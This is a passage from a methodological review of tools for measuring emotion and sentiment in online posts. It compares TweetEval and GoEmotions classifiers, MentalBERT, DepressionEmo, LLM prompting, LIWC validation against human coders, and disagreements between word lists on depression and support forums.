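The other common source of labels is *TweetEval* (Barbieri, Camacho-Collados and colleagues, 2020), a set of seven tweet-classification tasks. Its sentiment task uses about 59,000 tweets from an existing competition, labelled positive, negative or neutral. Its emotion task has only about 5,000 tweets, limited to those with a single emotion label and to the four most common emotions: anger, joy, sadness and optimism. Barbieri and colleagues also continued RoBERTa's pretraining on 60 million unlabelled tweets.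 This version had an average F1 of 0.79 for emotion on test tweets, against 0.76 for ordinary RoBERTa. Its F1 is higher than a GoEmotions classifier's, but that doesn't make it a better tool, because choosing among four emotions is much easier than choosing among 28 categories.

Classifiers trained on readers' labels also learn readers' mistakes. Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men*, found higher error rates for men's posts than for women's on TalkLife, a platform for sharing feelings where users tag their own mood. They also examined a separate dataset in which readers guessed the emotion behind written descriptions of events. Readers misjudged 27.8% of men's descriptions and 23.6% of women's, which suggests that the classifiers learned at least some of the gap from readers' labels.

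### The classifiers researchers download

Few researchers train their own classifier. Most download one, and the list of labels comes with it.

| Classifier | Labels |
|---|---|
| Twitter-RoBERTa (sentiment) | Positive, negative, neutral |
| SiEBERT | Positive, negative |
| Emotion English DistilRoBERTa | Anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise, neutral |
| BERT or RoBERTa trained on GoEmotions | 27 emotions and neutral |
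| Twitter-RoBERTa-large (emotion) | Anger, anticipation, disgust, fear, joy, love, optimism, pessimism, sadness, surprise, trust |

Jochen Hartmann trained Emotion English DistilRoBERTa on six datasets that included tweets, Reddit comments, students' accounts of their own experiences and television dialogue, according to *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026). This text is more varied than GoEmotions alone, but some of the labels probably come from readers and others from the writers themselves.

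*AIPsy-Affect* tested this classifier on the same texts that misled VADER, which convey an emotion through a situation without naming it. The classifier gave these texts an average probability of 0.44 of being emotional, compared with 0.24 for matched neutral versions. But it named the correct emotion for only 5.2% of them, below the 14.3% expected from guessing, and mostly chose disgust. On texts that contained emotion words, it was right 82.5% of the time. Some of the intended emotions, such as vigilance, have no obvious match among its seven labels, and one psychologist wrote all the emotional texts, so its accuracy on real posts is probably higher than 5.2%. Still, the classifier depends on emotion words even though it reads words in context. It might well detect emotion in a post like "Laid the table for two again" but give it the wrong label.

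Some researchers run several classifiers to reduce this kind of error. *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* (2026) applied three to Reddit posts because labels from a single model are noisy, and kept all the scores so that users can see where the models disagree. This is good practice, but two of the three, Hartmann's model and a RoBERTa trained on GoEmotions, share training comments, so their agreement may reflect the judgement of the same raters.

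### MentalBERT and DepressionEmo

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (*MentalBERT*, 2021) built two language models, MentalBERT and MentalRoBERTa, for text closer to peer support. They continued the pretraining of BERT and RoBERTa on 13.7 million sentences from seven subreddits, including r/depression, r/SuicideWatch and r/Anxiety, training the models to predict hidden words in the posts. The models learned no emotion labels, so a researcher must fine-tune them on labelled data before they can classify anything.

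MentalRoBERTa's extra pretraining helps a little. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned it and RoBERTa on eight datasets for detecting depression, stress, suicidal thoughts and other conditions. MentalRoBERTa's F1 was higher than RoBERTa's on six, but by less than 1.3 percentage points on five of those, and lower on the other two. None of the eight tasks was emotion classification, but *Mental Health Self-Disclosure on Social Media throughout the Pandemic Period* (2025) used vectors from both models to predict emotion labels on Reddit comments, and found MentalRoBERTa's more useful.

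*DepressionEmo* (Rahman, Ta and colleagues, 2024) contains 6,037 posts from subreddits on depression, loneliness and suicide, annotated with eight labels: anger, cognitive dysfunction (such as forgetfulness), emptiness, hopelessness, loneliness, sadness, suicide intent and worthlessness. The posts average 104 words, compared with 13 in GoEmotions.

The labels came from four existing models trained to judge whether one statement follows from another. They could therefore score whether a post supported a label such as "hopelessness" without any training on that label. A post received every label that at least two of the four models scored above 0.5. Three PhD students then labelled 100 random posts, under 2% of the data, as a check.

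Rahman and colleagues report kappas from 0.51 for emptiness to 0.97 for sadness among the students and the dataset's labels, but their own counts imply lower agreement for some comparisons. On hopelessness, one student's labels matched the dataset's on 68 of the 100 posts. The label appeared on nearly two-thirds of posts in both sets, so about 54 would match by chance, and kappa is only 0.30. ChatGPT also labelled the 100 posts, and it applied hopelessness and loneliness at significantly different rates from the dataset.

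The best classifier that Rahman and colleagues trained on DepressionEmo had a macro F1 of 0.76. The test posts had machine-made labels too, so that figure measures how well a new model reproduces the votes of four older ones. One of the four was a larger version of BART, the model used for the best classifier, which may have made its votes easier to reproduce. The dataset is still a useful source of relevant labels and long posts, but a researcher should have people label a sample of posts from the target forum before relying on a classifier trained on it.

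### Missing labels

A fine-tuned classifier can return only the labels in its list, and the lists fit support posts poorly. None of the downloadable classifiers in the table above has a label for hopelessness, loneliness or numbness. Demszky and colleagues tested "heartbroken" and "indifference" but removed them, along with boredom, doubt and calmness, because raters rarely chose them or disagreed about them. That was reasonable for general Reddit comments, but indifference is probably the closest of the removed labels to the numbness that depressed people describe. The TweetEval emotion set lacks even fear, so a classifier trained on it must label a panicked post as anger, joy, sadness or optimism.

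Posts about the missing emotions have to be given one of the available labels. Singha Roy, Basu and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability of Fine-grained Classification of Sadness and Depression*, found "I'm so depressed" and a comment about feeling lonely labelled as sadness in GoEmotions. The sadness score from a classifier trained on these labels can therefore rise because a forum's members are sadder, lonelier or more often depressed.

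Grouping the labels causes further problems, especially with replies. Demszky and colleagues' scheme for reducing 27 emotions to six puts every positive emotion, including caring and gratitude, under joy, and puts disapproval under anger. "Stay strong, we're here for you" would then count as joy. Worried, kind advice such as "please don't stop taking your medication" could count as anger, because "don't" is one of the words most associated with disapproval.

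### What "neutral" means

The meaning of "neutral" varies between classifiers and studies. GoEmotions raters chose it when they weren't certain that the writer was expressing any emotion, so the category includes both unemotional comments and ambiguous ones. *SuperTweetEval* (2023), the successor to TweetEval, defines it as "no emotion". *Topic-Aware Multi-Task Mental Health Classification with Active Learning-Based Stepwise Relabeling* moved confusion, curiosity and realization into neutral, whereas the original GoEmotions grouping puts them under surprise. A post that says "I don't understand why I feel like this" could therefore be labeled neutral in one study and surprise in another, even if both used the same classifier.

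To compare the tools, Smirnov and colleagues had to convert each one's output to positive, negative or neutral. They counted the Hartmann model's "surprise" label and VADER scores between -0.05 and 0.05 as neutral. SiEBERT has no neutral label, so it has to label a post about meeting times either positive or negative. Comparing how neutral a forum is under two tools means little unless the researcher has checked what each tool counts as neutral.

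### Long posts

BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, including its special markers, or about 2,000 characters at roughly four characters per token. RoBERTa-based classifiers have a similar limit. Mental-health posts in Hasan and Saquer's data averaged 1,285 characters, which is within the limit. Posts from r/CPTSD, a subreddit about complex trauma, averaged 1,840, so many of them are probably too long.

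Researchers handle text beyond the limit in different ways. They commonly cut it off, which on Reddit may remove the request for help or the one-line summary that many people put at the end. *How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?* (2019) compared several ways of shortening film reviews and news articles, and got the best results by keeping the first 128 tokens and the last 382. Researchers can also split the post into pieces, run each through the model and combine the results. Smirnov and colleagues dropped posts outside the range of 5 to 512 tokens, which removed only 1.5% of their TalkLife data. *DepressionEmo* left out posts over 240 tokens, or about 960 characters at four characters per token. The average mental-health post in Hasan and Saquer's data would be too long to include.

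Even a post that fits within the model's input limit may be a poor match for the training data. GoEmotions has no examples longer than 30 tokens, and most of them are labeled with one emotion. A classifier trained on it has to label a 300-token post that mixes emotions in ways its training examples didn't. Scoring each sentence separately keeps the inputs close to the training length and shows where in the post each emotion occurs. However, the classifier then loses the context from surrounding sentences. "My brother never rang" is much sadder when earlier sentences mention a birthday and a table laid for two.

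### Prompting a large language model

A researcher can also ask a large language model, such as GPT-4o, to label the post. The model has no fixed list of emotions or final classification layer, so the researcher writes the labels into an instruction, called a prompt, and the model generates its answer as text. The researcher can add "hopelessness" or "numbness" by editing the prompt for a few seconds, without labelling thousands of new examples. Newer models also accept far more than 512 tokens, so the prompt can include a whole post and the thread around it.

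The prompt now defines what is measured, and small choices in it can change the result. Smirnov and colleagues gave nine language models the same instruction to label the sentiment of "the sentence" as negative, neutral or positive. The instruction didn't define neutral or specify whether the label should describe the wording, a reader's impression or the author's feeling. For the widower's birthday post, the wording could be positive, a reader's impression sad and the author's feeling angry. The label "positive" would follow the instruction, but the researcher wouldn't know which of the three it described.

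*Navigating the Prompt Space* (2026) tested this sensitivity by asking GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash whether each open-ended survey answer expressed emotion. It varied whether the prompt included label descriptions, extra instructions and worked examples, and whether the model received answers in batches of 1, 10, 100 or 300. All of these affected performance. Prompts with more guidance tended to have higher F1 scores that varied less with batch size. Both models are now old, and newer ones may be less sensitive, but a study that doesn't report its prompt and batch size is still hard to repeat.

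The model version matters for the same reason. A downloaded classifier keeps giving the same scores, while a company can update or withdraw a commercial language model halfway through a study. Open-weight language models avoid this problem because researchers can run them on their own computers. Smirnov and colleagues used them mainly for privacy, to avoid sending users' posts to an outside company.

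Testing a language model fairly is also harder than testing a fine-tuned classifier. GoEmotions has been public since 2020, so a language model's training data may include the dataset's comments and labels. *Navigating the Prompt Space* avoided this by using survey answers that people labelled after the models' training data ended. Researchers should also be wary of a language model's self-reported confidence, which Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, describes as "notoriously poorly calibrated", meaning that answers given with 90% confidence aren't right 90% of the time.

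## LIWC against human coders in an online cancer support group

*Identification of Emotional Expression With Cancer Survivors* (McDonnell, Owen and Bantum, 2020) compared LIWC with trained human coders word by word. The text came from 63 women with breast cancer who joined an online support group as part of a 12-week trial. They wrote 165,754 words in discussion board posts to one another and in coping-skills exercises. The posts concern a physical illness, but because they are peer support, they resemble a depression forum more closely than the tweets and film reviews that Hutto and Gilbert used to test VADER.

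### How the coders marked emotion

Two trained coders read each sentence in context and decided whether it expressed emotion. If it did, they picked the word that "most acutely captured the emotion" and assigned it to a category such as anxiety, anger, sadness or optimism. They did not count physical suffering, such as exhaustion from chemotherapy, as emotion. The two agreed well (kappa 0.80) and settled their differences by discussion. A second pair, who reviewed a third of the text, agreed somewhat less (kappa 0.69).

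Picking the word that best captures an emotion is a strict standard. In "I was scared and miserable all week", the coders might have marked only "miserable". LIWC would probably count both words, and "scared" would then be scored as an error. So some of LIWC's errors are probably words that most readers would call emotional. The coders also used the categories of LIWC 2001, the oldest of the three versions compared, which could slightly favour that version on the narrower emotions.

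| | Coders | LIWC 2001 | LIWC 2007 | LIWC 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words marked as emotional | 1.8% | 4.8% | 6.1% | 6.1% |
| Words marked as positive | 0.9% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| Words marked as negative | 0.9% | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Recall, all emotion | | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Precision, all emotion | | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Precision, positive emotion | | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Precision, negative emotion | | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.37 |

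All three versions of LIWC found most of the words that the coders marked, but they marked about three times as many words overall. By the coders' standard, between two-thirds and three-quarters of LIWC's detections were wrong. The study's figures for LIWC 2015 give a kappa of about 0.40 between LIWC and the coders, half the kappa between the two coders.

LIWC was most precise on anxiety words (0.64 in the 2001 version and 0.50 in the 2015 version). Anger words were the hardest for it to find, and even the 2015 version missed 30% of those the coders identified.

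LIWC 2015 also over-counted positive words more than negative ones. It found more than twice as many positive words as negative, while the coders found as many of one as the other. Polite and practical language probably explains much of this. For example, "Welcome to the group" is a greeting, and lymph nodes that "came back positive" are bad news. The problem persists in the current version. *A multi-method phenotypic study of sex differences in pragmatic language in autism* reports that LIWC-22's word list for affect, its broadest category for feeling and tone, includes "welcome", "dork" and "hazy". The researchers wrote their own word lists instead.

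### Why high specificity doesn't prevent low precision

LIWC 2015 had a specificity of 0.955, meaning that it correctly left unmarked 95.5% of the words that the coders considered unemotional. McDonnell and colleagues call the specificity of all three versions "exceptional", but so few words are emotional that wrongly marking the other 4.5% results in a precision of 0.27.

| Per 10,000 words | Coders: emotional | Coders: not emotional | Total |
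|---|---|---|---|
| LIWC 2015: marked | 163 | 442 | 605 |
| LIWC 2015: not marked | 17 | 9,378 | 9,395 |
| Total | 180 | 9,820 | 10,000 |

LIWC finds 90.4% of the 180 emotional words, which is 163. It also marks 4.5% of the 9,820 other words, which is 442. Precision is 163/605, or 27%. The general formula, with prevalence as the true share of emotional words, is:

precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + (1 - specificity) × (1 - prevalence))

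Unemotional words outnumber emotional ones by about 55 to 1, so wrongly marking a small share of the unemotional words can produce more false positives than correct detections. To reach a precision of 0.80 with the same recall, LIWC would need a specificity of about 99.6%. Accuracy is also a poor summary. LIWC 2015 agreed with the coders on 95.4% of words, but a program that never marked any word as emotional would agree on 98.2%.

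Precision therefore depends on the text as well as the tool. With the same recall and specificity, it would rise to 51% in text where 5% of words were emotional and fall to 15% where 0.9% were. McDonnell and colleagues expect LIWC to do worse on writing by healthy people, who express less emotion than cancer patients. By the same reasoning, it might do better on a depression forum if its specificity held up there. It might not, because members of such forums use words like "depression" and "anxiety" to name diagnoses as well as feelings.

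### Larger dictionaries

LIWC's dictionary grew from about 2,300 words and word stems in 2001 to 4,500 in 2007 and nearly 6,400 in 2015. The 2007 version added emotion words such as "grace", "joke" and "openness", and began to count "confident" and "champ" as emotional. Compared with the 2001 version, it flagged about 7 more words that the coders had marked and about 120 more that they had not, for every 10,000 words of the women's messages. To reduce errors, the 2015 version counted "like" only in phrases such as "I like", but its overall precision was no better than that of the 2007 version.

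McDonnell and colleagues conclude that LIWC 2001 matches human coders best, but its F1 for all emotion was only modestly higher than that of LIWC 2015 (0.47 against 0.42). Their significance tests also treat each word as an independent observation, although all the words came from 63 women, so the results are less certain than the P values suggest. The more useful finding for a researcher is that adding words to a dictionary did little to improve its match with human coders.

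Several earlier studies reached similar conclusions, but they aren't independent confirmation. The coding system comes from Bantum's 2006 dissertation, *The reliability and validity of a manual coding system for identifying emotion*. Bantum and Owen (2009), in *Evaluating the Validity of Computerized Content Analysis Programs*, applied LIWC 2001 to the same women's messages and found a recall of 0.88 and a precision of 0.31. A rival program, Psychiatric Content Analysis and Diagnosis, had a recall of 0.83 and a precision of 0.19. McDonnell (2015), in *Comparison of Text Analysis Programs for Identification of Emotional Expression*, used the same messages again to compare the 2001 and 2007 versions of LIWC.

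Later papers sometimes cite this work more favourably than its results support. *A Linguistic Analysis of Future Perceptions of Parents of Adolescents With Complex Regional Pain Syndrome* lists Bantum and Owen's paper, along with an evaluation by Alpers and colleagues, among studies that found LIWC valid, reliable and superior to other programs. Bantum and Owen did judge LIWC superior to the other program they tested, but they also reported that more than two-thirds of LIWC's detections were wrong.

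### When the errors cancel out

A tool that is wrong about most of the words it marks can still be useful for comparing groups. With LIWC 2015's error rates, the share of words it marks is about 4.5% plus 0.86 times the true share. If two groups have the same false-positive rate, subtracting one group's score from the other's removes the 4.5% and leaves 86% of the true difference.

This may be why LIWC performs well in experiments. *Measuring Emotional Expression with the Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count* (2007) found that LIWC's emotion counts differed in the expected directions between people's written memories of sad and amusing events, and between reactions to sad and amusing film clips. Bantum also found few notable differences between manual and computerized coding in predicting how outcome measures changed over time. That could mean LIWC's errors had little effect on the predictions,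 or that neither kind of coding predicted much.

Proportional changes in LIWC scores are less safe to interpret than absolute differences. If the true share of emotional words doubled from 1.8% to 3.6%, the LIWC 2015 figure would rise by only about a quarter, from about 6.0% to 7.6%. The false-positive rate can also differ between groups, because forums where members thank and welcome each other more will have more positive words that express no particular feeling. Comparing positive with negative words within one forum is even riskier, because LIWC over-counts the two at very different rates.

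### A depression forum with more positive than negative words

Zingg, Singh and Myneni (2021), in *Analysis of Online Peripartum Depression Communities*, ran LIWC 2015 on 850 posts, averaging 94 words each, from a forum about depression after childbirth on the pregnancy website What to Expect. LIWC classed 4.09% of the words as positive emotion and 3.47% as negative. Taken at face value, these percentages mean that posts about depression were slightly more positive than negative.

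LIWC's error rates in the cancer group allow a rough correction of those figures. LIWC 2015 wrongly marked about 3.3% of the women's other words as positive and about 1.2% as negative. The corrected share is (the share LIWC marked - the false-positive rate) / (recall + specificity - 1).

| | LIWC 2015 | Calculation | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive words | 4.09% | (4.09 - 3.3) / 0.895 | 0.9% |
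| Negative words | 3.47% | (3.47 - 1.2) / 0.798 | 2.8% |

On this estimate, negative words were about three times as common as positive ones, but the ratio is very sensitive to small changes in the false-positive rates. Negative words would still be slightly more common (2.1% versus 1.9%) at the ends of the study's confidence intervals for specificity that most favour positive emotion.

The correction assumes that LIWC makes the same errors on both kinds of text, which nobody has tested. The cancer group was a narrow sample of women with one disease, most of them White and college-educated, with an average age of 50. They had not joined because of a psychiatric illness. The trial's first results appeared in 2005, so their messages contain little of today's online slang.

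Zingg and colleagues describe removing stop words (common words such as "of") from the forum posts and reducing the rest to their stems before their main analysis. If they ran LIWC on the shortened text, LIWC's percentages would be too high and the correction would not apply. *The words of our inner worlds*, a study of dreams and mind-wandering, left stop words in because some of them belong to the categories that LIWC counts.

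Zingg and colleagues also describe the depression forum's scores for anxiety (1.07%) and anger (0.35%) as very low, and suggest that this may reflect the forum's supportive nature. But words for any single emotion usually make up a small share of a text, and both scores are nearly twice the cancer group's LIWC 2015 scores (0.6% and 0.2%). A Tone score below 50 usually means that a text leans negative, but Zingg and colleagues interpret the forum's average of 39.52 as a sign that most posts were fairly objective.

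One of the study's examples shows how positive words build up in an unhappy post. The writer says she is unhappy with her life and hates her stepson and her house. She uses "love" three times, about her daughter, about her husband "most of the time", and about the family she wishes she had without her stepson. Only the first is straightforwardly positive, but LIWC would count all three the same way.

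### When a missed case is costly

McDonnell and colleagues argue that recall can matter more than precision. In assessing suicide risk, for example, a missed sign could have grave consequences, while a false alarm takes up some of a reader's time. On that view, the newer versions' gains in recall could justify their extra errors.

This argument applies poorly to these numbers, though it is sound for screening in general. LIWC's recall of 0.90 is for emotion words, not for people at risk, and someone can describe a plan to die without using an emotion word. False alarms are also far too common. If LIWC 2015's errors fell at random, it would mark at least one word as emotional in about 99% of 94-word posts in which the coders saw no emotion. A moderator who read every post with a marked word would then be reading nearly the whole forum.

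The narrower sadness category works better. LIWC 2015 found 86% of the words that coders marked as sad and wrongly marked about 0.3% of the others. On the same assumption, it would mark at least one word in about a quarter of posts that contained no sadness. Errors probably cluster in certain topics and writers, so the real share is probably somewhat smaller. The category could therefore help a moderator decide which posts to read first, as long as nobody assumes the remaining posts are safe.

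### LIWC-22

McDonnell and colleagues published two years before LIWC-22 appeared, and a small word-level test of the newer version had the opposite result. Hunter and Grant (2025), in *Is LIWC reliable, efficient, and effective for the analysis of large online datasets*, checked its output on 2,771 words written by eight users of a white nationalist forum. LIWC-22 marked 55 words as emotion, 54 of them correctly, and missed another 38, for a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.59. For anger, it marked 10 words, all correctly, and missed 14.

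Much of the contrast comes from what each team counted as a mistake. The cancer study's coders marked the words that expressed an emotion in each sentence. Hunter and Grant counted a word LIWC had marked as wrong only if it had a different meaning or function in context. They counted a word as missed if its dictionary definition or synonyms matched other words in the category. "Sorry", for instance, is missing from the affect category, which includes "regret" and "guilt". This method is lenient on precision and strict on recall, roughly the reverse of the cancer study's method.

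Some of the improvement in precision may still be real, because LIWC-22 counts emotion words separately from tone words. In the extremist posts, its emotion category covered 2.0% of words, close to the 1.8% that human coders marked in the cancer group. Its wider affect category covered 6% to 7%, similar to the emotion count in LIWC 2015. Researchers who want to measure expressed emotion with LIWC-22 should therefore probably use the emotion categories rather than affect or tone.

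Hunter and Grant's figures are a weak guide to peer support because they come from fewer than a hundred emotion words on a forum with a very different purpose. Gandy and colleagues tested LIWC-22 on comments about opioids, but against labels for whole comments, so their results don't identify which words it got wrong. With fairly little work, a research team could estimate LIWC's precision and recall for the posts it plans to study by having coders mark the emotion words in about 100 posts from its own forum without seeing LIWC's output. At 94 words per post, that sample would contain nearly 10,000 words.

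## When word lists disagree with one another

Coding posts by hand takes time, so researchers who doubt one word list often run a second to see whether the answer changes. In *Two is better than one*, Czarnek and Stillwell (2022) did this with LIWC and the NRC lexicon and got different answers to the same question.

### Do older people sound happier?

Czarnek and Stillwell looked for people who had announced their age on Twitter, for example by wishing themselves a happy 50th birthday, and worked out each person's age at every tweet. This gave them 4,878,690 tweets by 3,573 people aged 18 to 78. For each person at each age, they calculated the percentage of words that LIWC 2015 and the NRC lexicon list as positive and as negative.

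They were testing socioemotional selectivity theory, which holds that people who sense their time is limited put more effort into feeling good. If so, positive emotion should grow, or at least hold steady, in old age.

| | LIWC 2015 | NRC lexicon |
|---|---|---|
| Positive words | Rise until about 50, then drop sharply | Rise until about 65, then level off |
| Negative words | Most common under 25 | Most common over 70 |

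Positive emotion followed the theory's prediction when measured with the NRC lexicon and did the opposite when measured with LIWC. LIWC's drop is so sharp partly because the model fitted a parabola, which has to fall after its peak as steeply as it rose before it. But the peak is still in a different place with each lexicon. When Czarnek and Stillwell subtracted negative words from positive ones, the two curves looked fairly similar, so a study that reported only the net score would have missed the disagreement.

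They traced much of the difference to politics. Older users tweeted about it more, and the NRC lexicon lists many political words as positive, including "president", "vote", "justice" and "trump". On Twitter these words often appear in complaints. For example, the word that most often accompanied "credibility" was "lost". Czarnek and Stillwell removed 187 political words from the positive list and 22 from the negative list. The NRC curve for positive words then fell after age 50, much as LIWC's did. The two lists still disagreed about which age group was most negative.

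The explanation is plausible, but the test of it is partly circular. Czarnek and Stillwell removed the political words whose use went up as the LIWC score went down, which was bound to bring the NRC scores closer to LIWC's. A fairer test would have removed every political word without looking at LIWC first. The study also has no outside measure of how these people felt, so it can't show which list was right.

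Topic words could distort comparisons in a support forum, as "pain" might in the women's health forums that Zaman and colleagues studied. The NRC lexicon also lists 81 words, including "weight", as both positive and negative, so each use of one of these words raises both scores.

### How one common word can reverse a result

A word list may have hundreds of entries, but a handful of them usually account for much of the score. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether newcomers to a forum sound more positive than regular members, and gets these invented counts:

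| Per 1,000 words | Newcomers | Regular members |
|---|---|---|
| "Thanks" | 12 | 4 |
| All other positive words | 20 | 25 |
| Total positive words | 32 | 29 |

Newcomers score as more positive only because they thank people in advance for reading. Without "thanks", regulars score higher, 25 to 20. Removing a word reverses the result whenever the gap between the groups on that word is larger than the opposite gap on all the other words combined, here 8 against 5.

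In *Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter* (2020), Jaidka, Giorgi and colleagues compared more than a billion tweets with 1.73 million answers to a Gallup survey on well-being, averaged over 1,208 US counties. Counties that used more of LIWC's positive words were slightly less happy (r = -0.13). Three words, "lol", "love" and "good", made up about a quarter of the positive words counted, and people used them more in poorer and less happy counties. Without those three, the correlation was +0.13.

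Neither correlation is strong. Jaidka and colleagues also knew that the three words were associated with lower well-being in these same counties, so removing them was likely to help. LIWC's negative words correlated with the survey answers in the expected direction without any such changes. This is consistent with the results from the cancer support group, where LIWC over-counted positive words much more than negative ones.

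A researcher can easily check for this by recalculating the result with each of the most frequent words left out in turn. If leaving out a word changes the direction of the result, the next step is to read some posts containing that word. Deleting it isn't always right, because many people who write "thanks" in a support forum mean it.

### Three tools on r/depression

Chen and Sokolova (2021), in *Sentiment Analysis of the COVID-related r/Depression Posts*, scored text much closer to peer support. They collected posts from r/depression between February 2020 and January 2021 and kept the 11,807 that mentioned the pandemic and had more than ten words or other tokens. To avoid the cost of human labels, they ran three word-based tools: VADER, TextBlob and SentiWordNet. TextBlob is a Python library whose word scores were developed on film reviews, and SentiWordNet is a dictionary that gives words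 separate positive and negative scores.

| Tools giving the same label | Posts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| VADER and SentiWordNet | 8,333 | 71% |
| VADER and TextBlob | 7,516 | 64% |
| TextBlob and SentiWordNet | 6,814 | 58% |
| All three | 5,428 | 46% |

These shares make agreement look better than it is, because there were only two labels, positive and negative. With two labels and three tools, at least two tools must agree on every post. The three pair counts should therefore add up to the number of posts plus twice the number on which all three agree, and both come to 22,663. Any post that VADER scored as neutral must have gone into one of the two classes.

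Two tools that labelled posts by tossing a coin would agree on half of them, and three would agree on a quarter. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, must lie between 0.26 and 0.34 for VADER and TextBlob, depending on which tool gave more of the negative labels when they disagreed. That is low for two tools meant to measure the same thing.

Chen and Sokolova used the 7,516 posts on which VADER and TextBlob agreed as their benchmark, with 4,662 labelled negative and 2,854 positive. They trained several classifiers on these posts, and the best, BERT, matched the labels on 91.5% of the posts held back from training. They then used BERT to label the 4,291 posts on which the two tools had disagreed.

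The benchmark leaves out the hard posts. Two word lists tend to agree when a post's listed words are nearly all positive or nearly all negative, as in a plain thank-you or an angry rant. They are more likely to disagree on posts that mix gratitude with despair, which in a depression forum are often the ones a researcher most wants to label correctly. BERT scored 91.5% on the easier 64% of the data, then labeled the other 36% without having trained on any of it.

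The benchmark also keeps every post that both tools got wrong. It would probably include the invented "can't see the point" post from earlier with a positive label, and BERT's measured accuracy would rise if it repeated the mistake.

The rate of agreement says little about how common such mistakes are. Here are two invented cases that both produce agreement on 64% of posts:

| | Both tools right | Both tools wrong | Agreed labels that are right |
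|---|---|---|---|
| Errors mostly separate | 58% of posts | 6% | 91% |
| Errors often shared | 40% of posts | 24% | 63% |

Chen and Sokolova's counts are not enough to tell these cases apart. They read 200 posts by hand to find noise in the text, such as stray characters, not to check the labels.

The labels affect the study's conclusions. It found that 76% of posts about family were negative, compared with 48% of posts about relationships, whose typical words included "girlfriend", "date" and "miss". But most people writing about relationships in r/depression during a lockdown were probably not positive. Someone describing a breakup will often use words like "love" and "happy", so the gap may mainly reflect vocabulary. The study also reports 7,464 negative posts, but the benchmark and BERT's labels add up to 7,732.

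### What human labels add

Li, Karampatakis and colleagues (2025), in *The Promise of Large Language Models in Digital Health*, tested the same three tools against human labels. Five researchers with PhDs, one of them a family doctor, labelled posts from two British online communities for lung disease as positive, neutral or negative, using a shared codebook with rules for mixed and implied sentiment. The majority label was positive for 105 of the 200 posts from the asthma community, negative for 54 and neutral for 41.

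| Tool | Matched the majority label | Negative posts found | Negative labels that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| VADER | 60% | 61% | 53% |
| TextBlob | 52% | 33% | 40% |
| SentiWordNet | 48% | 39% | 36% |

Only VADER did better than calling every post positive, which would have matched the majority label 52.5% of the time. All three tools missed many negative posts, and TextBlob missed two-thirds of them. SentiWordNet was the least accurate here, although it agreed with VADER more than TextBlob did on r/depression, so agreement with VADER is evidently a poor guide to accuracy.

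The five experts didn't agree perfectly either (kappa 0.59). Adding any of the three tools as a sixth coder lowered the panel's agreement, to 0.41 with VADER. These figures won't apply directly to r/depression, because asthma posts are more cheerful and sorting posts into three classes is harder than into two. But 200 labelled posts were enough to show that two of the tools were close to useless on the asthma forum. Chen and Sokolova's 11,807 posts could not have shown this because they were unlabelled.

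### Different thresholds and different rankings

Two tools can disagree because one is gloomier overall, or because they differ about which posts are the gloomy ones. These invented scores for five posts show both, with any score below zero counting as negative:

| Post | Tool A | Tool B | Tool C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | -0.8 | -0.5 | 0.3 |
| 2 | -0.4 | -0.1 | -0.6 |
| 3 | -0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | -0.3 |
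| 5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | -0.1 |

Tool B's scores are tool A's plus 0.3, so both tools rank the posts in the same order. A labels three posts negative and B only two, but this is a threshold disagreement, and moving B's cut-off to 0.3 removes it. Tool C also labels three posts negative but agrees with A only on post 2. No cut-off can remove this disagreement, because C ranks the posts differently.

Threshold disagreements mainly affect percentages. A claim that 60% of a forum's posts are negative depends heavily on the tool, but a claim that posts got more negative over a year could still hold with a different cut-off. Ranking disagreements affect nearly everything else, including which posts a moderator should read first and which group of members sounds worse. The two lists disagreed about ranking in the case of older Twitter users, because they put the age groups in different orders.

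Baumartz, Bagci and colleagues (2024) showed in *You Shall Know a Tool by the Traces it Leaves* that each sentiment tool's scores follow a consistent overall pattern. They ran nine English tools, including VADER, TextBlob and several transformers, on tweets, Wikipedia articles and *New York Times* articles. They trained a small classifier to identify which tool had produced a batch of scores, using only 13 simple statistics of the scores, such as the mean, the spread and the percentiles. Its average F1 was 0.93, and it reached 0.99 with batches of 1,000 documents. After they reduced every tool's output to positive, neutral or negative, it still averaged 0.80. It failed only on English speeches from the European Parliament (0.17), which they attributed to too little training data.

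The study presents the ease of telling the tools apart from their scores as evidence of bias. This is a good reason not to compare one study's VADER average with another's TextBlob average, but it can't show that the tools rank texts differently. Celsius and Fahrenheit thermometers are just as easy to tell apart from their readings, yet they always agree on which day was hotter. The study's better evidence on ranking is the low correlation between the tools' scores for the same texts.

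*The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* compares three sentiment tools on a sample of 60,551 Reddit posts about social groups, such as those defined by race, age or disability. Stanza, a neural network that labels each sentence, classed 64.0% of the posts as negative, compared with 35.1% for VADER and 20.3% for TextBlob.

With gaps this large, 43.7% of the posts would have been negative for one tool and not for the other even if Stanza and TextBlob had ranked every post identically. Agreement barely improved when the team adjusted each tool for its overall skew, so the tools also differ considerably in which posts they rank as more negative.

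Differences in threshold were more of a problem for emotion classifiers on the same sample. A classifier trained on GoEmotions labelled 83% of posts neutral, far more than the others did, and kappas between pairs of classifiers ranged from 0.01 to 0.33. Equalizing how often each classifier used each label raised the range to between 0.09 and 0.43, but most of the disagreement remained.

Any researcher with two tools can run the same check. They first correlate the raw scores by rank, then label the same share of posts negative under each tool, say the lowest-scoring 30%, and see how far agreement rises. If it rises a lot, they can use a sample of human labels to set the cut-off. If it doesn't, they need human labels to decide which tool to use.

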